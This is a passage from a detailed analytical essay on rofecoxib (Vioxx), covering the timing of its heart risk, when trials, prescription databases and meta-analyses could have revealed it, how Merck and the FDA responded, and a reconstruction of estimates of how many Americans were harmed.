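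The difference in blood pressure had appeared by the fourth week. Over the trial, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) rose by an average of 3.4 mm Hg on rofecoxib and fell by 0.5 on placebo. But when Bresalier and colleagues adjusted for each patient's changes in blood pressure, the relative risk of a thrombotic event fell only from 1.92 to 1.87. They thought blood pressure was unlikely to explain the extra events, although it might have contributed.

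APPROVe could show almost nothing about clots in the first weeks, because only one patient in each group had had a confirmed event by the end of the fourth week.

Most of the data from VICTOR, another placebo-controlled trial, came from before month 18. Kerr, Dunn and colleagues (2007), in *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, gave British patients 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo after surgery for bowel cancer. They had planned to enrol 7,000 people and treat them for two or five years. When Merck withdrew the drug, they had enrolled 2,434, and half of those on rofecoxib had taken it for 7.4 months or less. Only 4% of patients had taken their tablets for more than two years.

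Fifteen patients on rofecoxib and six on placebo had a confirmed thrombotic event during treatment or in the following 14 days. The relative risk was 2.66 (confidence interval 1.03 to 6.86). If the drug were harmless for 18 months, a trial like this should have found little or no difference.

The result is fragile, however. More of the rofecoxib patients had diabetes, and after adjustment for this and other risk factors the relative risk was 2.41, with an interval from 0.93 to 6.26. A blinded panel judged the cases, but doctors reported 11 of the events after learning which tablets their patients had taken. Cancer also makes clots more likely, so the timing might differ in people without it. Kerr and colleagues wrote that the trial lacked the statistical power to compare risks by length of treatment.

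They also argued that the risk began before 18 months because half of the events occurred in patients treated for less than a year. This is weak evidence, since about two thirds of all the patients had been treated for less than a year. The comparison with placebo is better evidence. Nissen pointed out in Patient Care's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* (2007) that the curves in VICTOR began to separate almost from the first day, but only 21 patients had events, so the shape of those curves is no more reliable than the shape of APPROVe's.

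Longer follow-up had a different effect in VICTOR than in APPROVe. Over the two years after the trial closed there were 14 more events, six of them in the rofecoxib group, which lowered the overall relative risk to 1.50 (0.76 to 2.94). The danger may fade after a short course of treatment, or doctors may have reported events less carefully after the drug was withdrawn, as Kerr and colleagues suggest.

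VIGOR lasted 13 months at most, so its whole excess of thrombotic events arose within the period that Merck called safe. If the risk takes 18 months to appear, naproxen must have produced the entire difference by preventing 58% of thrombotic events. The only other possibility is that the 50 mg dose used in VIGOR causes harm sooner than 25 mg does. The cardiologist Eric Topol said that four trials pointed to a risk in the early weeks, namely VIGOR, VICTOR, study 090 and ADVANTAGE. ADVANTAGE compared rofecoxib with naproxen for 12 weeks in more than 5,500 people with osteoarthritis, and like VIGOR, it does not show how much naproxen contributed.

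### Timing in ordinary patients

Medical records cover far more heart attacks than these trials, so researchers can use them to study the first days and weeks of treatment. But the patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, which leaves the comparisons more open to bias.

Bresalier and colleagues cite one such study of patients aged 65 or older, in which the risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib was higher during the first 90 days but not afterwards. This is nearly the opposite of what they reported in their own trial. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal found that a quarter of rofecoxib users who had a heart attack had it within 14 days of the first dose, according to HealthDay. That figure is hard to interpret without comparing the rate of heart attacks with the rate among similar people who did not take the drug. If many people took rofecoxib for only a few weeks, many heart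 attacks among users would happen early even if the drug was harmless.

*Risk of acute myocardial infarction with NSAIDs in real world use* (Bally et al., BMJ, 2017), the largest study of the question, made that comparison by pooling the individual records of 446,763 people, including 61,460 who had had a heart attack. The odds of a heart attack were 1.58 times as high in people who had taken rofecoxib for one to seven days as in people not taking an NSAID (95% interval 1.07 to 2.17). Use for longer than a month did not appear to carry a greater risk than shorter use.

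Taken at face value, this result rules out a delay of even a month. But the illness that leads someone to start a painkiller sometimes raises the risk of a heart attack itself, and a patient may take a pill for chest or shoulder pain that is the first sign of a heart attack. The same study found similar increases in the first week for ibuprofen, diclofenac and naproxen. All of these drugs may cause heart attacks quickly, which is plausible because they all block COX-2 to some degree. But a bias that affects everyone who starts a painkiller would also produce similar increases for different drugs.

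The relative risk from a drug can be highest at the beginning and fall later even if the drug's effect on any one person has not changed. If the drug mainly harms people who are already prone to clots, many of them will have a heart attack early or stop taking it. Those still taking it a year later will be less prone to clots on average, so the relative risk among them can be lower.

### How much of the delay is left

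The claim that rofecoxib was safe for the first 18 months never had good support. It depended on reading 22 events against 20 as proof of no difference, and VIGOR, VICTOR and the medical records all suggest an earlier risk. A rough pooling of VICTOR with the first 18 months of APPROVe gives a relative risk of about 1.5 against placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 2.49, so these two placebo-controlled trials don't prove an early risk by themselves. Some of VICTOR's patients took the drug for longer than 18 months, but too few to matter much. The case for an early risk is good mainly because the other evidence agrees with the two trials, and because rofecoxib lowers prostacyclin production within days.

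A weaker version of Merck's claim could still be true. The relative risk may have been modest at first and grown over the years, as it would if clotting caused the early heart attacks and plaque or blood pressure added more later. The late results from APPROVe fit this, and the test in the analysis plan came fairly close to significance. But the relative risk did not change much over time in the final analysis, and Bally and colleagues found no greater risk with longer use. The increase in risk most likely began within weeks, or at most a few months. Whether it then grew is unclear, and there is no particular reason to date its start to month 18.

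Measuring the early risk reliably would have taken a much larger trial. Detecting a relative risk of 1.5 with 80% power requires about 190 events, which at the placebo rate in the first half of APPROVe means following about 9,000 people for 18 months. Merck's programme included a trial of that size. According to the company's January 2005 background document for the FDA's advisers, more than 15,000 men were to take 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo for six years, to test whether the drug prevented prostate cancer. Like VICTOR, that trial ended when rofecoxib was withdrawn, before it had recorded enough heart attacks to show when the risk began.

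## When the risk could have been known

The APPROVe trial settled the dispute over rofecoxib's heart risk in September 2004, but Merck and the FDA had other evidence long before then. Doctors were reporting heart attacks, health insurers held records on thousands of users, and Merck had finished dozens of trials. In 1999 there was too little evidence to show that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, and in 2000 the case rested mostly on the VIGOR trial. By the end of 2002, these sources together made a good case that it did, at least at 50 mg a day.

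### What doctors' reports could show

Regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports, which doctors send in when they suspect that a drug has injured a patient. These reports help detect unusual illnesses but are much less useful for heart attacks. A doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib could not notice a doubling of the risk. At the placebo rate in APPROVe, one of those patients would have a heart attack or stroke about every two and a half years if the drug was harmless, and about every 15 months if it doubled the risk.

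Doctors who do suspect a drug often don't report their suspicion. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. Regulators also can't tell from the reports how many patients took the drug, or how many of them would have had a heart attack anyway. So analysts compare the reports about different drugs, and investigate a drug if heart attacks make up a much larger share of its reports than of the others'.

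In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues applied this method to the World Health Organization's collection of reports. Their test for an alarm was whether they could be fairly confident that heart attacks were at least twice as common among rofecoxib reports as expected. The reports first met that test in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. The collection eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. Although 93% of these heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, most were reported only after news coverage had linked them to the drug.

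Patadia and colleagues also found no reports before the end of 2003, which is hard to believe. The search terms they list include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", the usual medical name for a heart attack, so the search may have missed earlier reports. According to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of the reports on rofecoxib from 1999 onwards. Doctors filed most of the reports until the VIGOR paper appeared, and after that the number from lawyers grew substantially. Some doctors evidently suspected the drug early, but their reports could not establish whether its users were having more heart attacks than other people of the same age with sore joints.

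### What prescription records showed

Health insurers record which prescriptions their members collect and which members go to hospital, so researchers can count heart attacks without waiting for anyone to suspect a drug. These studies are observational, meaning that patients and doctors choose the treatment and the researchers only record what follows. Their main weakness is confounding, because people who take a drug may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their hearts.

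Wayne Ray and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published the first important study of high-dose rofecoxib in October 2002. It was a cohort study, which follows groups of people over time and compares their rates of illness. The groups came from Tennessee's Medicaid programme and included 24,132 people who used rofecoxib, about 152,000 who used other NSAIDs and about 203,000 who used none. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Linked to Increased Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (2002) reports how many people were hospitalised with a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease.

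| Drug | Cases | Cases per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 190 | 11.6 |
| Naproxen | 245 | 11.6 |
| Celecoxib | 74 | 13.1 |
| Rofecoxib, 25 mg a day or less | 55 | 13.6 |
| Rofecoxib, more than 25 mg a day | 13 | 21.0 |

Ray's group estimated that people on high-dose rofecoxib had a 70% higher risk than people who took no NSAID. (The newsletter puts the absolute increase at about two percentage points, but the rates it gives work out to slightly less than one point a year.) The table also allows a comparison with naproxen, as in VIGOR. Before any adjustment for differences between the patients, high-dose users had 1.81 times the rate of naproxen users, with a confidence interval of about 1.04 to 3.16. At the lower doses the ratio was 1.17, with an interval of about 0.87 to 1.57, which includes 1.

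So the study supported VIGOR's finding at the dose VIGOR used, though with only 13 cases, and left the risk at the ordinary dose unresolved. It was stronger evidence against the naproxen explanation. If naproxen prevented most heart attacks, its users should have had far fewer of them than ibuprofen users, but the two rates were the same.

David Graham, the FDA scientist who later testified to the Senate, worked with Ray and with Kaiser Permanente, a health plan covering six million Californians, on a larger, nested case-control study. From 1.4 million people who had filled an NSAID prescription between 1999 and 2001, they identified 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. They matched each case with up to four people of the same age and sex, from the same region, who had not had such an event by the date of the case's heart attack or death. Then they checked which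 drugs everyone had been taking on that date. This design gives much the same answer as following the whole cohort but requires detailed histories for only about 40,000 people.

It reports odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when an illness is uncommon. Among the cases, 10 people were taking more than 25 mg of rofecoxib and 4,658 had stopped taking NSAIDs more than two months earlier. Among the controls, the numbers were 8 and 18,720.

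odds ratio = (10 ÷ 4,658) ÷ (8 ÷ 18,720) = 5.0

The ratio fell to 3.00 (1.09 to 8.31) after adjustment for other illnesses and medicines. Compared with people taking celecoxib, it was 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11). These figures are alarming, but they depend on 18 people taking the high dose.

For all doses of rofecoxib together, the odds ratio was 1.59 compared with celecoxib (1.10 to 2.32) and 1.34 compared with past users of NSAIDs (0.98 to 1.82). The two differ because celecoxib users had an odds ratio of 0.84 compared with the same past users, and 1.34 ÷ 0.84 is 1.59. As in VIGOR, some of the apparent harm from rofecoxib comes from the good results of the comparison drug. Celecoxib probably does not protect the heart, since it raised the risk in a placebo-controlled trial. Confounding may have made it look safer than it was, and if so, 1.34 is the better estimate for rofecoxib.

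Graham's group could adjust for some of the confounding. Celecoxib users already had more heart disease than rofecoxib users, and correcting for this raised the odds ratio from 1.32 to 1.59. The records did not include smoking, family history or aspirin bought over the counter. To find out whether these mattered, the researchers telephoned a random sample of the controls, and 817 answered. Aspirin use ranged from 19% among celecoxib users to 28% among naproxen users, and smoking varied little. The answers make a large error less likely, but only 81 of the 817 were on rofecoxib.

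Other studies gave conflicting results, which Karha and Topol collect in a table. The versions here add Graham's published figures.

| Study | Use of rofecoxib | Compared with | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, 2002 | More than 25 mg, new users | No NSAID | 1.93 |
| Mamdani, 2003 | Any | No NSAID | 1.0 |
| Solomon, 2004 | First 30 days | Celecoxib | 1.40 |
| Graham, 2005 | Any | Celecoxib | 1.59 |
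| Graham, 2005 | 25 mg or less | Past NSAID use | 1.23 |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Mamdani's study of older patients did not assess high doses separately, and most rofecoxib users took 25 mg or less, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase in risk at that dose. Solomon's study of more than 54,000 people aged 65 or over found that rofecoxib users also did worse than people on no NSAID. McGettigan and Henry later pooled 23 observational studies of NSAIDs and estimated a 33% increase in risk at 25 mg (1.00 to 1.79) and more than a doubling at higher doses, according to Patient Care Online.

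An increase of a third is well below the near doubling in APPROVe. Prescription records tend to understate a drug's effect because some people collect tablets and never take them. But confounding can also produce an error of about a third. A careful reader could have doubted the result for the ordinary dose until a trial confirmed it, but the result for 50 mg was much harder to doubt.

### How soon a database would have raised the alarm

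Graham's study covered prescriptions up to December 2001, but he did not present it until 2004. Several researchers have since asked what would have happened if someone had monitored such records continuously.

The number of patients would not have been an obstacle. When the comparison group is very large, its contribution to the uncertainty almost disappears, and the number of events needed among users of the drug is:

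events needed on the drug = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln relative risk)²

For a relative risk of 1.5, this is 48 events, which would take about 4,100 person-years at the rates in APPROVe. American pharmacies filled about 20 million prescriptions for rofecoxib in 2000. If each lasted a month, a database covering 1% of users would have recorded that many person-years in about three months. Confounding was a harder problem than collecting enough data.

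Patadia and colleagues searched seven databases in Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and the United Kingdom, which together covered about 30 million people. They found a signal by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the voluntary reports produced one. Heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use as without it (2.84 to 6.72). The ratio then fell each year, to about 2. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct for confounding, and that delays in getting the data could have postponed the signal by six months to a year. A ratio of 4.5 is too high to be the effect of the drug alone, judging by the placebo-controlled trials. Perhaps the first patients to receive rofecoxib were unusually ill, in which case the signal would have been correct but partly caused by their poor health.

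Comparing patients with themselves avoids some of this trouble. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used a case-crossover design on British general practice records. They took people who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and checked whether each had been on rofecoxib in the three months before the event and in earlier three-month periods. Smoking habits, genes and most long-term illnesses cancel out because each person is their own comparison. This method detected a risk in 2001, when rofecoxib had been on the market for two years, with a ratio of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). A nested case-control study of the same records detected it after three years, with a ratio of 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81).

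Moslemzadeh and colleagues point out that the faster method has its own bias. While a drug's sales are rising, anyone is more likely to be taking it now than a year ago. If 10% of patients took a harmless drug in the earlier period and 20% in the later one, the odds ratio would be 2.25. Rofecoxib's sales rose steeply in its first two years, and the case-crossover estimate fell to 1.83 once the researchers included all five years. They also cite a Danish study that used people without heart attacks to correct for such trends. That study detected the signal after a year and a half, compared with three and a half years for an ordinary cohort study.

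In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) counted heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without tracking which patients took which drugs. Each month they added the difference between the actual rate and the 1997–98 average to a running total. An alarm would sound if the total passed a threshold, which they set to give one false alarm every 50 months. The alarm sounded in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, and stayed on for four years from November 2000. Admissions were 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale than before and after, and returned to normal when Merck withdrew it. Admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and aortic aneurysm did not follow the same pattern.

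Rofecoxib cannot have caused most of the rise, despite the striking match. Americans filled about 25 million prescriptions for it in 2001, which at a month each is about 2 million people taking it at any time. Even if all of them were among the roughly 80 million Americans over 50, only 2.6% of that group would have been exposed. Doubling their risk would raise the group's total number of heart attacks by 2.6%. Adding celecoxib, with similar sales and a similar assumed risk, brings the figure to about 5%. Something else must have changed in Boston. Cardiologists adopted a new definition of a heart attack in 2000, based on a more sensitive blood test, which may have contributed to the rise but would not explain the fall in 2004. Far fewer people were taking rofecoxib at the time of the January 2000 alarm, and a system with that threshold would have had roughly a one in five chance of a false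 alarm in the 13 months after the baseline period.

All these researchers also knew which drug and which illness to look at. A real surveillance system would have had to monitor thousands of pairs of drug and illness. If it tested 1,000 harmless pairs at the usual 5% level, about 25 would appear to show harm by chance, so rofecoxib would have been one of many alarms. It would still have stood out more than most, because VIGOR had already suggested a risk of heart attacks. A linked database could probably have given a useful answer in 2001 or 2002. That answer would have been a reason to run a trial quickly, and for the high dose it might have been enough to act on.

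### Adding up the trials

Trials are free of most of this confounding, and by 2001 Merck had many of them. Each was too small to measure the heart risk against placebo, but a meta-analysis can combine their results. It averages the logarithms of the relative risks and gives more weight to trials with more events:

pooled ln(relative risk) = Σ *w* ln(relative risk) / Σ *w*, where *w* = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

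In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add trials in date order and recalculate the combined result after each one, to see when the answer became clear. Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. Someone who tests a harmless drug five times as data accumulate, at the 5% level each time, has about a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result.

Within weeks of the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled 18 trials in people with arthritis or back pain. They dated each trial by when its results first reached the FDA, a conference or a journal. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). A year later it was 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02), with 64 heart attacks. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the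 drug several years earlier.

That conclusion needs more support than the pooled figure gives it. VIGOR alone, with its 20 heart attacks against 4, supplies about 30% of the total weight. By the formula above, removing it lowers the relative risk to about 1.6, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2. The comparison drug matters too:

| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of heart attack (95% confidence interval) |
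|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |
| NSAIDs other than naproxen | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |

Merck's explanation predicts this pattern. Jüni and colleagues replied that the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41). That is true, but with so few heart attacks the test had little power, so it does not show that the comparison drug made no difference.

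The better argument that naproxen did not explain the difference came from 11 observational studies, which together suggested that naproxen lowers the risk of a heart attack by 14% (1% to 25%). Merck-funded studies found more protection than the others. If 14% is right, rofecoxib's own relative risk in the naproxen trials would be 2.93 × 0.86, or about 2.5. But most of this evidence appeared in 2002 or later, and three of the 2002 studies supported some protection. The pooled trials showed in 2000 that patients did worse on rofecoxib than on naproxen, but it took roughly two more years to show that naproxen's benefit was far too small to explain the difference.

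Jüni and colleagues also reported that study 090, the small trial in which Graham said the risk was nearly seven times as high, reached the FDA in 2000. Graham testified that the agency had the result before approval, but he seems to have been mistaken, since he later wrote in a paper that the trial was done after approval.

### Why Merck's own analysis found nothing

Merck's 2001 pooled analysis, which attributed the VIGOR result to naproxen, covered more than 28,000 patients. Its main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes. The relative risk with rofecoxib was 0.84 against placebo (0.51 to 1.38), 0.79 against NSAIDs other than naproxen (0.40 to 1.55) and 1.69 against naproxen (1.07 to 2.69).

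Jüni and colleagues suggest several reasons why this result differed from their own. A combined count dilutes an effect on heart attacks, and in their trials strokes were equally common with and without rofecoxib (relative risk 1.02). Merck also included events that no independent committee had checked. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 3.88 in trials with such a committee and 0.79 in the rest. Unchecked diagnoses can hide a harm, but most of the trials with a committee also used naproxen and most of those without one did not, so this comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of the committee from that of naproxen.

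They also raise the possibility that Merck merged patients from different trials without properly accounting for which trial each patient was in. An invented example shows how this can make a risk look smaller. In a trial of older people, 40 of 1,000 have a heart attack on a drug and 20 of 1,000 on placebo. In a trial of younger people, 50 of 5,000 have one on the drug and 5 of 1,000 on placebo. The drug doubles the risk in both trials. When the trials are merged, 90 of 6,000 people (1.5%) have a heart attack on the drug and 25 of 2,000 (1.25%) on placebo, so the drug appears to raise the risk by only a fifth. Many of Merck's trials put more patients on rofecoxib than on placebo, but it is unclear how much this affected the company's result.

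In 2009, Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues avoided the naproxen question by pooling the individual records from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials. HCPLive reports that these trials had enrolled 20,152 people for between four weeks and four years. The researchers counted clotting events together with deaths from any cause. The relative risks at successive dates come from HealthDay, and their confidence intervals come from the published abstract.

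| Data up to | Relative risk of a clotting event or death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

In December 2000 the estimate was high but very uncertain. By June 2001 it was borderline statistically significant, and by April 2002, the month of the new label, it was clearly past the threshold for significance. Given the repeated checks, the 2002 result is moderate evidence.

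Ross's and Merck's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Merck's confidence interval against placebo extends to 1.38, so it includes the 35% increase that Ross's group found for June 2001. Merck had failed to detect a risk and described this as reassuring. The remaining difference comes largely from what each side counted. Ross's group counted deaths from any cause, many of them in trials that Merck was running for a different disease.

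### The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Inflammation may contribute to Alzheimer's disease, so Merck tested whether rofecoxib would slow the disease or delay its onset. It gave people with Alzheimer's or milder memory problems either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo. These trials were well suited to detecting a heart risk because the patients were old, the treatment was long and there was a placebo group. Merck found no excess of clotting events among patients taking rofecoxib and cited this as evidence that VIGOR's result was due to naproxen.

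But more patients died on rofecoxib than on placebo. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from the lawsuits to reconstruct what Merck knew about two of the trials. In April 2001 Merck's statisticians counted every death, including those after patients had stopped the tablets. They found 34 deaths among 1,069 people on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77). Psaty and Kronmal write that Merck did not give this analysis to the FDA or publish it promptly. In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA a safety report based on deaths during treatment, which listed 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo.

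The second set of figures looks much less worrying, with a relative risk of about 1.7 and an interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.1. Leaving out deaths after treatment can hide a harm, as a similar rule may have done in APPROVe, but it cannot fully explain the difference here. Excluding deaths can only lower a count, yet the placebo count rose from 12 to 17, so the two analyses must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their cut-off dates.

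Merck replied that it had told the FDA about the deaths, that they had many different causes with no pattern suggesting the drug was responsible, and that its critics had consulted for plaintiffs' lawyers. The point about causes has some force, because a drug that kills through clots should increase clotting events, and these trials did not show an increase. In APPROVe, the number of deaths was also the same in both groups. The trials are therefore poor evidence that rofecoxib causes heart attacks, and including deaths from them makes Ross's pooled result harder to interpret as a measure of heart risk.

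But Merck could have acted without knowing the cause. A threefold difference in deaths between rofecoxib and placebo, with a confidence interval well above 1, should go to an independent safety board at once. According to Psaty and Kronmal, the FDA's questions in December 2001 revealed that the trial still running had no such board. Its patients had memory problems and were taking rofecoxib in the hope of preventing a disease, so they had little to lose by stopping.

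### Merck and the FDA after 2001

Karha and Topol accuse Merck of calling each new study flawed, and of never running a trial in patients who already had heart disease, the group most at risk from the drug. They accuse the FDA of passively waiting for more data.

In the published exchange over *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer answers that the company set up independent panels to judge heart events and kept studying rofecoxib in large trials. That is true, and one of those trials, APPROVe, produced the result that ended sales. But Merck designed APPROVe to study bowel polyps and began recruiting before it knew the results of VIGOR. It did not speed up its investigation of the heart risk after VIGOR gave it reason to.

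Merck's board commissioned an inquiry from John Martin, a retired federal judge. In September 2006, after about 20 months of work, he reported that senior managers had acted with integrity and had legitimate reasons for their decisions, given what they knew at the time. Martin had access to far more internal material than most of the company's critics, but he was working for a board that faced thousands of lawsuits, and he mainly examined whether the managers had behaved honestly. They could have sincerely believed the convenient explanation, that naproxen accounted for the difference, and still been wrong not to test it. Merck's research chief had doubted in writing that naproxen could account for all of it.

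The FDA had less power than Karha and Topol imply. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the agency could ask for a new trial of a drug already on sale but generally could not order one. It could still have warned doctors without Merck's agreement, or threatened to withdraw the drug's approval. Its treatment of Graham suggests it did not welcome bad news. Karha and Topol report that colleagues harshly criticised his Kaiser study and that he had to share the data with Merck before they became public.

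Some specialists thought even the withdrawal was a mistake. The rheumatologist Maarten Boers, who had advised Pfizer and Novartis, argued in the same exchange that for most patients the danger of an ulcer or bleed is far greater than the danger to the heart, and that the evidence never justified removing rofecoxib. The VIGOR results do not support his argument at 50 mg, since the extra thrombotic events outnumbered the serious stomach events avoided. His argument is stronger for people at high risk of bleeding and low risk of heart disease, and a regulator could have kept a lower dose on sale for them.

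### Missing data and neglected data

From March 2000 until about the middle of 2001, the uncertainty was mostly due to missing data. The available evidence could not show how much of the difference in VIGOR was caused by rofecoxib, but Merck and the FDA could still have steered patients on 50 mg towards other drugs. The high dose remained popular, and Graham's group reports that it made up 17.6% of American rofecoxib prescriptions between 1999 and 2004.

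Merck could also have obtained the missing data by 2003. A trial needs about 6,700 person-years to detect a 43% increase in heart attacks and strokes if the background rate is 3 per 100 person-years, which is plausible for patients with heart disease. Merck could have recruited 6,700 such patients in 2001. Giving them a drug suspected of causing heart attacks would have raised a serious ethical objection, though doctors were already prescribing it to similar patients without counting the heart attacks and strokes that followed.

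After mid-2001, how people used the evidence mattered more. Merck held the death counts from the Alzheimer's trials, and the pooled comparison with placebo was becoming unfavourable to rofecoxib. The Kaiser records that Graham later analysed were complete by the end of that year. By October 2002, anyone who put the evidence together would have had VIGOR, a significant excess risk over placebo in the pooled trials, Ray's results at high doses, and little sign that naproxen protected the heart nearly enough to explain the VIGOR result. No outsider could do this, because Merck had not published all the trials. The FDA could have asked for the records, but it did not pool them.

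That evidence would have justified stopping long-term use of 50 mg and adding a prominent warning about 25 mg. It would probably not have justified complete withdrawal, because the evidence against 25 mg was still a modest pooled increase in risk and observational findings that confounding could explain. The withdrawal came four and a half years after the VIGOR results, and roughly the last two of those years are therefore hard to blame on a lack of data.

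## How many people were harmed

The best-known estimate is that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. David Graham's group published it in January 2005 with their Kaiser Permanente study, without the FDA's approval, according to FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study*. They multiplied the amount of rofecoxib Americans took by a heart attack rate and by relative risks from Merck's trials, rather than counting patients. Some of those inputs fit ordinary patients poorly, and the true number is probably lower, though still in the tens of thousands.

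### Rebuilding the estimate

The paper gives these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| US prescriptions, 1999 to September 2004 | 106.7 million |
| Share above 25 mg a day | 17.6% |
| Relative risk at the high dose, from VIGOR | 5 |
| Relative risk at the ordinary dose, from APPROVe | 2 |
| Background rate | 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 person-years |

For each dose, the calculation is:

excess cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

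Subtracting 1 removes the heart attacks that would have happened without the drug.

The paper does not say how long a prescription lasted, and without that nobody can turn prescriptions into person-years. Working backwards from the published totals gives about 25 days, a plausible length for a monthly prescription that some people did not finish. With 25 days, the calculation comes out like this:

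| Dose | Person-years | Cases expected without the drug | Excess cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.29 million | 10,200 to 15,900 | 40,600 to 63,800 |
| Ordinary | 6.02 million | 47,600 to 74,700 | 47,600 to 74,700 |
| Both | 7.31 million | 57,700 to 90,600 | 88,200 to 138,500 |

The high dose accounts for less than a fifth of the prescriptions but nearly half of the excess cases, so the total depends heavily on VIGOR's ratio of 5. That ratio has a wide confidence interval (1.68 to 20.13), so the excess at the high dose alone could be anywhere from 7,000 to 194,000 cases, even at the lower background rate. The published range does not include this uncertainty, because its two ends differ only in the background rate.

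### Do the trial ratios fit ordinary users?

VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen, so its ratio is too high if naproxen prevented some heart attacks. The best later evidence on this comes from the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration (2013), in *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The Collaboration pooled 280 trials of NSAIDs against placebo and 474 trials of one NSAID against another, using individual patients' records where it could get them. High-dose naproxen had a relative risk of 0.84 for major coronary events, meaning non-fatal heart attacks and coronary deaths, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.35. Taking 0.84 at face value lowers VIGOR's ratio from 5 to 4.2 and the national total to between 80,000 and 126,000. (The correction is a little circular, since trials of COX-2 inhibitors against naproxen helped produce the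 0.84.)

How long people took the drug matters more. About 20 million Americans used rofecoxib, according to the Senate Finance Committee hearing record, so 7.3 million person-years of use averages about four and a half months each, compared with 2.4 years for patients in APPROVe. If Merck had been right that the risk began only after 18 months, most American users would have stopped before it started, and the excess at the ordinary dose would be much smaller than Graham's group calculated.

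The pooled trials give some support to applying the ratio to short-term users. The trials lasted less than a year on average, yet coronary events were 1.76 times as common on COX-2 inhibitors as on placebo (1.31 to 2.37). The Collaboration found only limited evidence of a higher risk in the first six months (P = 0.06), but also no sign that the relative risk grew with longer treatment.

Many people also took rofecoxib only when their joints hurt. In the large trials for which *A Comparison of Cost Effectiveness Using Data from Randomized Trials* gives a treatment length, patients took their drug every day for between 12 weeks and three years. Someone who takes half the prescribed tablets has about half the expected exposure, or less if the drug's effect takes time to build up. Multiplying a ratio from daily users by the number of days that prescriptions covered therefore exaggerates the harm.

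The ratios from the Kaiser study avoid this problem. The study used prescription records, so missed tablets had already lowered its ratios, as they should for a calculation that starts from prescriptions. The Kaiser patients had also taken rofecoxib for less than four months, on average, when they had their heart attack or died. The ratios, relative to people who had stopped taking NSAIDs, were 3.00 at the high dose and 1.23 at the ordinary dose. Using these instead of 5 and 2 lowers the total to between 31,000 and 49,000.

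Those figures have weaknesses too. The ratio of 1.23 has a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.71, so the study did not establish any harm at the dose most people took. The ratio may also be too low, because whatever made celecoxib look protective in the Kaiser records may have made rofecoxib look safer than it was. Celecoxib also looks slightly protective in *What do we know about communicating risk*, which cites a relative risk for cardiovascular events of 0.96 for celecoxib and 1.26 for rofecoxib, compared with people taking neither kind of drug.

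### How ill were the users?

The background rate matters as much as the ratios, since doubling it doubles the estimate. Graham's group used two background rates per 1,000 person-years, 7.9 from CLASS, a large trial of celecoxib, and 12.4 from Tennessee's Medicaid programme. Both may be too high for Americans in general. The comparison patients in CLASS took ibuprofen or diclofenac, which probably cause heart attacks too, and people on Medicaid are poorer and sicker than average.

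Rates from other sources are much lower. Placebo patients in APPROVe had 2.7 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, and using that rate would reduce the total to about 30,000, even with the trial ratios. The rate of serious coronary disease across the whole Kaiser study was 3.5, but most of those patients were on ibuprofen, and many were much younger than the typical rofecoxib user.

Graham's rates are still more realistic than APPROVe's, because Merck's trials excluded many people with heart disease. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that in one study 42% of rofecoxib users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. He added that naproxen users in the community had about eight times the heart attack rate of naproxen users in VIGOR.

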